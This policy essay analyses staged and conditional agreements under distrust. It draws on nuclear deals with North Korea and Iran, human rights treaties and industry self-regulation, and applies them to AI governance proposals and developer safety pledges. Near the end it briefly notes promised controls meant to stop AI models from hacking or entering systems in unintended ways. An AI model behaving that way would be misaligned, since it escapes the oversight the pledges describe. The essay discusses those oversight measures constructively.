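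A trustworthy party gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits its partner. An exploiter gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits its partner. Either kind gets −1 if its partner exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. The first step has the same payoffs multiplied by *a*, so if *a* is 0.5, half as much is at stake as in the second step. Each party believes the other is trustworthy with probability *t*.

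An exploiter that imitates a trustworthy party in the first step always gives up *a* compared with cheating at once. In return, it has a probability *t* of finding a trusting partner to exploit in the second step, for an expected gain of 2*t*. Imitation therefore brings no net gain when *a* ≥ 2*t*.

The first step must also not be too risky. A trustworthy party that cooperates gains *a* now and 2 later if its partner is trustworthy too, and loses *a* if its partner is not. When trust *t* is below a half, cooperating is worthwhile as long as *a* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

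| Chance that the partner is trustworthy | Smallest informative first step | Largest first step a trustworthy party will risk |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| One in five | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| One in ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| One in twenty | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Kydd concludes that trustworthy rivals can always find a suitable first step, however suspicious they are. That is correct in this version, but the range of suitable first steps becomes too narrow to be much help. If two governments each think there is a one-in-twenty chance that the other is trustworthy, their first step must be worth between 10 and 11 percent of the second, and nobody can measure the value of an AI inspection that precisely.

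Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all students, play the game for small sums of money. The mechanism worked, but only weakly. When the first step was a fifth the size of the second, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves, hardly more than their share of all players. When the first step was twice the size of the second, they made nearly 85 percent of these moves, but many trustworthy players now found it too risky to cooperate. Pairs of trustworthy players did best when the size of the first step was between these two extremes.

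Low trust reduced cooperation more than Kydd's theory predicts. When players had a one-in-three chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, two trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second step 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the first step was a sensible size. The players were students playing strangers for a dollar, so the result may not apply to governments, but the experimenters made the rules as favourable to the theory as they could.

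A different experiment suggests that parties should choose the steps themselves. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) let players decide how to divide the stakes of a prisoner's dilemma between two rounds. Players gradually moved towards putting a little over a third of the stakes in the first round, close to the division that had earned the most in an earlier experiment. They also cooperated more when a player had chosen this division than when a computer had imposed it. Andreoni and colleagues don't know why, but proposing a sensible first step may signal good faith.

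Staged concessions need penalties for cheating, but penalties make each step less informative. *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* shows that a party which firmly rewards cooperation and punishes cheating gives even hostile partners a reason to cooperate. This helps the party in the short run, but it learns little about which partners are hostile. Ten years of compliance under heavy inspection may show only that the inspections worked, and the inspected party could behave differently once they end.

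### How staging fails

Negotiators like to begin with what they can agree on, so the hardest concessions tend to come last. By then, the early steps may have relieved the pressure that led the parties to negotiate. The agreement can appear to work for years because no party has yet had to make a difficult concession.

A party that plans to exploit an agreement has most reason to leave just after it receives the last thing it wants. If the most valuable benefit comes at the end, the party's good record until then will persuade others to hand it over. Leaving that benefit until last may also make the other side suspect that it will never arrive.

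Some benefits also can't be taken back. A government can stop sending money, but it can't reclaim what the recipient has spent or make foreign engineers forget what they learned. And a new government may refuse to honor its predecessor's deal after the other side has done its part.

All of this happened in two nuclear agreements, one with North Korea and one with Iran.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

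In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The crisis lasted 18 months and ended with the Agreed Framework, which American and North Korean negotiators signed on 21 October 1994. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* sets out the order of the steps:

1. North Korea would immediately freeze its small reactor and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon, and stop building two larger reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would watch the freeze.
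2. The United States would arrange deliveries of fuel oil to replace the lost electricity. NTI gives the schedule as 150,000 tons by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that.
3. An international consortium, KEDO, would build two modern reactors that were less useful for making weapons. It aimed to finish the first in 2003.
4. Once much of that work was complete, but before the key nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would let inspectors find out how much plutonium it had already made.
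5. As the parts arrived, North Korea would send its spent fuel abroad. It would dismantle its old reactors before the second new one was finished.

The early steps went fairly well. North Korea froze the sites, and between 1996 and 2000 American-funded teams sealed the spent fuel in containers. The oil arrived, though sometimes late. But relations worsened after North Korea tested a long-range missile in 1998, and KEDO didn't pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. By then nobody expected the reactor to run before 2008.

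The hard question in step 4 therefore never came up. The CIA thought that before 1994 North Korea had hidden enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Inspectors needed three or four years to investigate and Washington wanted them to start early, but the agreement allowed North Korea to wait.

Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly seeking equipment to enrich uranium, another way to make bomb material. The freeze covered only plutonium, but the framework also bound North Korea to work towards implementing a 1992 declaration that ruled out enrichment. *Agreed Framework*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the State Department official who coordinated the deal as saying that the US government knew of this cheating from 1998. In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea and announced that it had admitted to the programme, which North Korea then denied.

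The deal fell apart within three months. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart its reactor, expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, and declared on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

North Korea broke its promise on enrichment. The United States had fallen far behind on the reactors, and in 2002 it sent mixed signals about its promise not to threaten North Korea with nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington could have demanded an end to enrichment without giving up the plutonium freeze, but opponents of the deal saw a chance to end it. One of them, John Bolton, then a senior official, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for".

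### The Iran nuclear deal

Negotiators tried a limited deal with Iran before a bigger one. Under the interim agreement of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent and began diluting or converting the roughly 200 kilograms it had at that level. The percentage is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It is less than 1 percent in natural uranium, 3 to 5 percent in power station fuel and usually about 90 percent in bombs. In return, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money in instalments over six months. Either side could have quit without losing much, and both kept to the deal while they negotiated the bigger one.

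Iran concluded the full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on 14 July 2015. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium during that time. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges. Inspectors would closely monitor its enrichment sites and track its uranium from the mine onwards.

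Iran had to act first. By mid-January 2016 it had removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia and poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January, and the other parties lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day. The US Treasury secretary estimated that Iran could then freely spend about $50 billion of its foreign reserves.

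The deal also had an automatic penalty. Any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so neither Russia nor China could protect Iran from the sanctions. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, a permanent member could use its veto to protect a state accused of a breach.

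But the penalty could be used only against Iran. On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began restoring American sanctions, even though inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its enrichment limits. Iran had twice slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water in 2016. Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. Iran could do little in response except break its own promises.

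Iran waited more than a year after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, then breached the deal in stages. It announced each breach and offered to reverse it if European governments made up for the lost trade, using Osgood's method of gradual, announced steps to threaten rather than to conciliate. It exceeded the limits on stockpile and enrichment in July 2019, restricted inspections in February 2021, and reached 60 percent enrichment that April. By June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at that level, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

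Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. Russia and China called the move invalid. The United States had tried to use the same power in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the 2015 nuclear deal.

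The Iran deal also postponed a hard question about Iran's past nuclear work. In December 2015 the IAEA reported that Iran had run an organised effort to develop a bomb before the end of 2003, and its board then closed the inquiry. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared. The board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, a day before Israel attacked.

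### Who gained the time

Defenders of the Agreed Framework argue that it limited how many nuclear weapons North Korea built. The American diplomat Thomas Hubbard concluded that without it, North Korea could have had as many as 100 by 2003. That upper estimate assumes that North Korea would have finished and run its larger reactors without anyone stopping it, but even ten weapons would have been a serious setback.

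Critics reply that North Korea got eight years of oil and diplomacy while it looked for another way to build a bomb. They add that it kept its spent fuel, which by the CIA's estimate held enough plutonium for several weapons, and could turn back to it when the deal collapsed. The freeze did stop plutonium production, but it left North Korea able to start again within weeks.

American officials estimated that Iran had needed two or three months to make enough material for one bomb before the deal, and would need about a year under it. The enrichment limits held for three and a half years. Critics thought Iran was collecting the money and waiting for the limits to expire. Its rapid progress after 2019 shows that it had kept the skills to rebuild, as they feared, but also how much the limits had held it back. Nobody can know what Iran would have done when the limits expired, because the United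 States left the deal before then.

The Iran deal is easier to defend than the North Korean one, because its inspectors were looking for the most likely ways of cheating and the United States committed the first major breach. In both cases, the time gained was valuable only if somebody used it to settle what the deal had left out. The Clinton administration was close to a further agreement with North Korea when its term ended, but the Bush administration didn't complete it.

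### Conditional and staged proposals for AI

Each step in the nuclear deals depended on what the other party had done, whereas many AI proposals tie duties to what the technology can do.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Missing enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | A model gains a named dangerous ability | Add safeguards first, or delay | The company judges its own model and can rewrite its policy |
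| Conditional AI safety treaty | Training uses more than a set amount of compute | Pass audits, and pause if the risk is unacceptable | The developer's own government has to make it obey |
| MIRI treaty draft | Training passes 10²² or 10²⁴ operations | Get approval and accept monitoring above the lower limit; stop at the higher one | Nobody stands above the two leading powers |

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, published a primer on if-then commitments by someone who helped develop the idea. In its main example, the trigger is a model that can guide a malicious user through making a weapon of mass destruction with a substantial chance of success. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent such help, and must protect its weights from terrorists. If it can't do this, it shouldn't release the model or even store it.

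This bargain appeals to people who disagree about whether dangerous models will arrive, and when. People who expect them soon can also expect safeguards soon, while people who don't expect them at all agree to little more than testing. When the primer appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had policies of roughly this kind, and 16 companies had said they would write such policies.

However, the trigger is hard to observe. The ideal test would ask novices to build a weapon with the model's help, which nobody can do safely, so developers use easier tests such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably safe in this respect, but the researcher Luca Righetti argues, in work that Scholefield and colleagues review, that passing them doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to treat such a model as safe. An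 if-then commitment also doesn't protect a careful company from a careless one, because the duty applies whether or not competitors have accepted it.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty with a trigger that outsiders can measure more easily. They favour a compute threshold as a first filter, followed by audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. The thresholds in proposals of this kind range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold would need regular revision as algorithms improve. Two of the researchers they review suggest yearly meetings in Geneva, and two others suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Each revision is another negotiation, in which a state that has fallen behind can hold out for better terms.

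The treaty's institutes could order a pause but could not enforce it themselves. A government would have to enforce the order against its own national champion, even if that meant losing its lead.

The MIRI team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the strictest duty, a halt to training above a compute limit, and the longest series of steps leading to it. The steps begin with secure lines between officials, continue with verification trials between the United States and China, and end with the halt. Several models that existed when the team wrote its draft, including DeepSeek-R1, were trained with more compute than the halt would allow.

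The opening steps prove very little by Kydd's standard, because a government that intended to cheat would still be willing to install a secure line. The trial of verification is a better test, since it exposes real sites and a cheat would want to avoid it. Even so, letting a rival's engineers into a data centre is a far smaller concession than giving up the most valuable AI research in the world. The draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, force against outsiders, but if Washington or Beijing broke the deal, the other would have only the remedies it has now.

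### Designing the steps

The nuclear cases suggest that each side should be able to withdraw a benefit about as quickly as the other can withdraw its concession. Fuel oil suited this purpose because North Korea burned each delivery and needed the next, whereas a finished reactor would have been hard to take back. For AI, renting a rival computing time in a data centre abroad is safer than selling it chips, because the owner of the data centre can cut off access, while a seller can't easily recover chips.

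Exposure should also be roughly equal at each step, and a good measure of it is how long a concession takes to undo. Iran gave up material and equipment that took years to replace, in return for sanctions relief that an American president could end with a signature. The MIRI team estimates that the nearest Chinese AI company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States stopped first and China followed a month later, that month would use up a sixth of the lead. Steps that limit capability therefore need to happen on the same day, while a step such as sending the first incident report doesn't.

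Penalties for a breach should be automatic, proportionate and binding on both sides. The UN sanctions on Iran could return without anyone's approval, but the United States faced no similar penalty when it left the deal first. With North Korea, nobody had agreed on the penalty for a breach outside the plutonium freeze, so Washington imposed almost none in 1998 and the full penalty in 2002. An AI agreement could specify in advance, for example, that a late report suspends one exchange of information and a refused inspection suspends the next delivery of compute.

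The parties should also test the hardest issue early, on a small scale. This goes against the lesson of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which succeeded because Khrushchev set the hardest issue aside. Demanding full inspections from North Korea in 1994 might have meant no freeze at all, but the country could have opened one disputed site in the first year in return for extra oil. If it had refused, Washington would have learned something important while it still had nearly everything left to withhold.

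## How signing can benefit a party that does not comply

Carrying out an agreement in stages limits what a party can gain before it has done its share, but signing can give it legitimacy immediately. A party that mainly wants legitimacy can sign, ignore the agreement and still be better off.

### Paying for signatures and paying for compliance

A party deciding whether to comply with an agreement has four amounts to consider. F is what it gains by signing, whether or not it complies. C is what it gains only if it complies. K is what it loses by complying. D is the penalty for not complying multiplied by the chance of being caught, so a penalty of 4 with a one-in-four chance of being caught counts as 1.

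A party that signs and complies gets F + C − K. A party that signs and ignores the agreement gets F − D. Complying is therefore at least as good as ignoring when

C + D ≥ K

F doesn't appear in this condition because a party that signs gets it whether or not it complies. Raising F attracts more signatories but doesn't give them a reason to comply.

The table gives three invented examples, in which complying always costs 2 and a party that doesn't sign gets 0.

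| F | C | D | Sign and comply | Sign and ignore | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Signs and ignores |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | Signs and complies |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Just willing to comply |

The third row has the same penalty and total reward as the first, but a party receives one unit of the reward for complying rather than for signing. A party that complies gets 1.5 in both rows, while a party that ignores the agreement gets 1 less in the third. Negotiators who can't increase the penalty can therefore improve a deal by withholding part of the reward until the other party complies.

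Keeping insincere parties out altogether is harder. Suppose complying would cost another party 5. Even on the terms in the second row, it would sign and ignore the agreement, because doing so would leave it 2 better off, while complying would leave it 0.5 worse off overall. It would decline to sign only if D were greater than F, which here means a penalty above 3.

The four amounts can also affect one another. If customers would abandon a company that broke its safety pledge, the standing it would lose counts toward D. But the standing a party gets for signing may make it harder to punish. A minister who has publicly praised a company as responsible will be embarrassed if it is found to have cheated, and may prefer not to investigate closely.

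### Where the legitimacy gain comes from

Recognition matters most to a party whose standing is in doubt. Signing an agreement with a great power makes an isolated government look like one that others have to deal with, and a small AI company looks like an industry leader when it signs a pledge alongside the leaders.

Signing can also relieve pressure on a party to change. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, points out that some of the people applying that pressure may want the signature as much as the signatory does. For example, an investor who hopes to do business in a repressive country needs to reassure worried shareholders and customers. A ratified treaty is enough for that, so the investor has little reason to check whether the country's prisons have changed.

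A voluntary promise can delay a binding rule. In 1998 European carmakers promised the European Commission that they would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. Average emissions fell from about 185 grams in the mid-1990s to about 154 by 2008, still above the target. The European Union adopted a binding limit only in 2009. The promise gave the carmakers about ten years without one and let the Commission show that it was acting on climate change without a fight over legislation.

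An agreement can also divide a party's critics. Some will defend a modest deal as better than nothing, others will attack it as a sham, and the two groups will spend time arguing with each other. If an AI company invites one safety organisation to help write its pledge, that organisation has a reason to defend the pledge even after the company starts to neglect it.

Finally, the less trusted party gains credibility from its association with the more trusted one. A developer can tell customers that a government institute has tested its model. A government with a poor record on surveillance can announce a safety partnership with a respected developer, whatever it plans to do with the models. Sometimes both sides gain, as President Trump and six technology companies did from the publicity when they signed the White House Accord.

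### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a good place to look for countries that sign without complying, because these treaties lack the usual penalties. A country that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to raise their own tariffs, but no government will respond to torture abroad by threatening to torture its own citizens. D is therefore often close to zero, while F can be considerable.

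Hathaway compared treaty commitments and conduct in 166 countries over nearly 40 years, in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics. Countries that had ratified the main worldwide treaties usually had slightly better records. On a scale from 1 (little or no torture) to 5, countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture averaged 2.70, and those that hadn't averaged 2.76. But countries with some of the worst records had ratified about as often as those with the best. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, as had 47 percent of those in one of the worst categories.

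Hathaway then allowed for other influences, such as wars, wealth and democracy. She found no treaty reliably associated with better conduct, and several associated with worse conduct. Full democracies did better in some areas. For instance, those that had ratified the convention on women's political rights had more women in parliament than expected. But those that had ratified the torture convention had worse torture records than expected.

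She argues that governments are rewarded "for positions rather than effects" when nobody checks what they do. Ratifying a treaty may then replace reform by relieving pressure that might have led to it. She says her results don't prove this, because countries with worse records may be more inclined to ratify, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

Article 21, an optional part of the torture convention, lets other countries file complaints against a member that accepts it, which raises D a little. Countries with worse torture records were less likely to accept it. Those that did averaged 2.06 on the torture scale, compared with 2.85 for the rest. But once Hathaway allowed for other influences, accepting Article 21 made no clear difference to how much a country tortured. The risk of complaints seems to have kept some insincere countries out without changing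 how the others behaved, which makes accepting the article better evidence of good conduct.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They graded each country's repression every year on a five-point scale, based mainly on the US State Department's annual reports, and counted how many of six core United Nations treaties it had ratified. To measure each country's links to outside activists, they counted the international non-governmental organisations to which its citizens belonged.

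Ratifying more human rights treaties was associated with more repression. In the model, a typical dictatorship with no links to such organisations has a 32 percent chance of widespread repression (the middle grade on the scale) if it has ratified none of the treaties, and a 46 percent chance if it has ratified all six. For a democracy, the chance rises from 21 to 33 percent. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

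Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call these ratifications empty promises. They suggest that some governments use a treaty as a shield, since a country that has just ratified is harder to criticise. Their data can't distinguish this from the simpler possibility that some governments were becoming more repressive anyway and the treaties couldn't stop them.

Links to international organisations had the opposite effect. For a dictatorship that had ratified all six treaties, strong links lowered the chance of widespread repression from 46 to 37 percent. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think that activists use the treaties to shame governments, including those that never meant to keep them. But the count of links includes every kind of international organisation, so it may partly measure how open a country is.

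The political scientist Beth Simmons gives a more hopeful account of human rights treaties in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She argues that other countries were never likely to enforce these treaties, and that researchers should look for enforcement inside the countries that sign. A ratified treaty can put reform on a government's agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court, and persuade people that a protest might succeed. She expects the largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, because people in a stable democracy need a treaty less and people in a harsh dictatorship risk too much by invoking one. An average across all countries can easily hide an effect that appears mainly in the countries between these extremes.

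In the terms used here, Simmons argues that D can grow after a government signs. A government may join when its courts are weak and nobody dares to sue, then find ten years later that judges take the text seriously. A developer that publishes a safety pledge runs a similar risk, because the pledge gives employees and journalists a written standard to hold the developer to. The risk arises only if someone can see what the developer does and is free to speak about it.

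The measurements may also be misleading. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that the organisations that monitor abuses have become stricter. They look harder and in more places, and they count more kinds of treatment as abuse. In the 1960s and early 1970s, for example, state agents in Guatemala often made opponents disappear, but Amnesty International didn't document this until 1976 because it was concentrating on political prisoners. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that it might in future classify as torture acts it had previously placed in a less serious category. If the standard rises as fast as conduct improves, a country's score will stay the same.

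Fariss dealt with this by combining the annual reports with records of specific events such as mass killings. Researchers update these records when new evidence appears, so he treated them as a fixed baseline and estimated how far the standard in the annual reports had moved. His estimates, which cover 1949 to 2010, show that respect for human rights has improved, and that countries that ratified the torture convention have better records than those that didn't. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights*, extended the analysis to other treaties and again found a positive relationship.

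Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had considered a related problem. For a small sample of countries, they compared the State Department's reports on torture from before and after each country ratified the torture convention. The reports didn't consistently become longer or more detailed, which is reassuring about the amount of reporting but doesn't show whether monitors had come to judge the same conduct more harshly. Another of their results fits Fariss's explanation quite well. When they allowed for differences between years, the association between treaties and worse abuse fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. Ratifications and strictness both increased over time, so if an analysis ignores the year, stricter monitoring can easily look like an effect of ratification.

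Fariss hasn't shown that the treaties caused the improvement, and other researchers dispute that the standard changed as he describes. His baseline also consists of the most extreme abuses, which may not follow the same trend as beatings in police cells. But his work makes it hard to maintain that signing treaties makes governments more repressive. The more modest conclusion still holds that governments with terrible records sign readily when signing has few consequences, so a signature alone is weak evidence of what a government will do.

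The same problem could affect studies of AI agreements. If outside testers get better at finding problems each year, developers that admit them may seem to have increasingly dangerous models, while developers that refuse will appear to have no problems. Researchers would need some tests that stay the same from year to year.

### Responsible Care

Companies also make empty promises. In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant owned by an American company in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The chemical industry feared strict new laws, and in 1988 its main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and dealing with local communities. Members assessed their own progress, and in the early years the programme did not require outside checks.

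Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Members didn't clean up faster than non-members, and some results suggest they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties.

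In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported worse results for pollution. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Companies report these releases themselves, so more honest reporting by members could explain part of the difference, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

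A companion study of the same years, however, found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 69 percent. The programme's penalties were equally weak for accidents and pollution, so they can't explain why it reduced accidents but not pollution. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A company that prevents accidents gets much of the benefit itself, so C is high. Membership may then have helped mainly by spreading knowledge of how to prevent accidents. AI developers might likewise keep a promise to protect their models from theft more reliably than a promise to study slow harms to the public.

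In the mid-2000s the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. King and Lenox's data and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data end before this change, and much less research covers the years since. Certification should raise D, but perhaps not for the conduct that matters most. These auditors check that a company has procedures and follows them, and a plant can pass that test and still release more toxic waste than its neighbours.

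### The Singapore summit

On 12 June 2018 Donald Trump met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in Singapore. No sitting American president had met a North Korean leader before, although Kim's father had also wanted such a meeting. They shook hands in front of alternating American and North Korean flags.

In their joint statement, Trump promised security guarantees and Kim promised to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". The statement didn't define denuclearisation, set a date or mention inspections. At a press conference afterwards, Trump announced he would suspend large military exercises with South Korea. The Agreed Framework of 1994 had at least tied American fuel oil to a nuclear freeze that inspectors could monitor.

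Kim gained in several of the ways described above. The summit gave him the recognition his family had sought for decades. That day, China's foreign ministry suggested that the United Nations could adjust its sanctions if North Korea complied with its resolutions, which showed how a summit could weaken the coalition enforcing the sanctions. Trump gained too, and wrote the next day that there was "no longer a Nuclear Threat from North Korea". Six weeks later, his secretary of state told senators that North Korea was still producing material for bombs.

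The two leaders met again in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United Nations lifted its most damaging sanctions. Trump thought this was too little, and they left without an agreement. North Korea resumed short-range missile tests that May and intercontinental missile tests in 2022.

The summit's defenders can point to real benefits. The two leaders had threatened each other with nuclear war in 2017, and they stopped in 2018. North Korea released three American prisoners and returned the remains of some soldiers from the Korean War. It didn't test an intercontinental missile for more than four years. The United States could have restarted the exercises at any time, and it kept its main sanctions, so Kim never got the money he wanted.

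It is unclear how much of this the meeting itself achieved. Kim had already announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests in April, saying that his weapons programme no longer needed them. But Trump had agreed in March to meet him, so the halt may have been one of Kim's concessions in exchange for the meeting.

The bigger weakness was that Kim promised too much. He probably believed that nuclear weapons kept him in power, so no reward or penalty on offer came close to outweighing what he would lose by giving them up. A written ban on long-range missile tests would have been a much smaller concession, and other countries can detect such tests from a distance. Trump could have agreed to meet only when Kim signed such a ban, though Kim might have refused, and Trump also wanted the summit.

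### Deciding whether to negotiate

None of this means that a party should refuse to deal with an opponent it distrusts. Robert Mnookin, a negotiation scholar at Harvard Law School, considers that decision in *Bargaining with the Devil* (2010). His devil is an opponent who has deliberately harmed you, or seems willing to, and whom you don't trust. He recommends comparing the costs and benefits with five sets of questions:

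1. What are each side's interests?
2. What can each side do if they don't negotiate?
3. Is there a possible deal that both would prefer to those alternatives?
4. What would negotiating cost, including damage to reputation and any bad precedent?
5. If they reach a deal, is the other side likely to carry it out?

An opponent may gain standing from the talks even if the talks fail, so the legitimacy gain belongs under the fourth question. The fifth question depends on C, D and K. People can easily answer one of these questions and think the matter is settled. Someone angry about the opponent's standing may never ask whether a useful deal exists, and someone who has found a useful deal may overlook the drawbacks of the talks.

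Mnookin warns that people usually decide by instinct and then look for reasons. Some see the opponent as a monster and assume anything good for it must be bad for them. Others want peace so much that they explain away every warning. He advises people not to make the assessment alone, and to start with a presumption in favour of negotiating that good reasons can overturn. He also thinks leaders who decide for others shouldn't let their own moral feelings override the assessment. A company founder may refuse on principle to deal with a government she despises, but that choice is harder to defend if the public bears the risk.

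Two of Mnookin's cases show why the answer varies. In May 1940, as France was collapsing, the British foreign secretary Lord Halifax wanted to find out through Italy what peace terms Hitler might accept. Winston Churchill refused. He doubted that Hitler would offer acceptable terms or keep to them, and he feared that the public would lose the will to fight once it knew about the talks. Mnookin thinks Churchill was right, because merely starting to negotiate could have done lasting damage.

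In 1985 Nelson Mandela turned down the South African government's offer to release him from prison if he renounced violence. Accepting would have given the government a public victory before it had conceded anything. Later that year he began to seek secret talks with the government, at first without telling his colleagues in the African National Congress, many of whom would have objected. Because the talks were secret, the government got little public credit for them, and both sides could find out whether a deal was possible before they had to defend one.

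Mnookin's presumption in favour of talking may be too strong when an opponent wants only the talks. If a government uses each new round to put off sanctions, every round harms the other side, even though the harm from any single round looks small. The other side should set a date by which the government must have done something that others can check, and decide beforehand what to do if it hasn't.

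Refusing to negotiate also has drawbacks. When the Agreed Framework broke down in 2002, the Bush administration said it wouldn't bargain until North Korea gave up its uranium programme. The refusal avoided rewarding a party that had broken its word, but it didn't stop North Korea from building a bomb. Talks might also have failed, but Washington gained little during the time it refused them.

A party that won't talk also learns less about its opponent. Two governments with no contact on AI may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. A developer that cuts off a hostile government loses an easy way to warn it about a dangerous flaw in a model that government already uses. Officials on the other side who argued for cooperation will have no results to point to, which helps their rivals.

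A party can often hold talks and still limit how much legitimacy the other side gains from them. Technical staff can meet without cameras, and the two sides can agree not to advertise the talks. A joint statement can list unresolved disputes so that neither side can present a narrow deal as a general endorsement. A government institute can let a developer mention the institute's tests only for the model tested, and only for a limited time.

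Some leaders will agree to a deal only because they want the ceremony, so the other side can delay the ceremony until the agreement is working. If two presidents want to announce a hotline for AI emergencies, their officials could first run it for six months, with unannounced test calls at night. The presidents would appear together only once both sides had answered reliably, which would give each president a personal reason to make sure their side answered the calls.

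## Developers' voluntary pledges to governments

AI developers have made three main safety pledges to governments: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. None of them includes a penalty, so D, the expected penalty for ignoring a pledge, is low. A company also gets much of its reward on the day it signs. Companies promised quite different things in each pledge, and some of the promises have since become law.

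### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

1. to have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking
2. to share information about risks with governments and other companies
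3. to protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards
5. to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. to publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how safe they are
7. to study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. to use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer

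The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 could have signed and taken on very few obligations. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model.

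### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

In its framework, a company had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached them. It promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't reduce the risk enough.

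This pledge is the if-then commitment described earlier, now made to governments. But the company chooses its own thresholds and can withhold details that would reveal too much sensitive commercial information.

### The White House Accord of 2026

The Accord is one page long, and President Trump posted a copy on his social network, Truth Social, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes the four layers of control that they promised:

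1. internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether they work
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor

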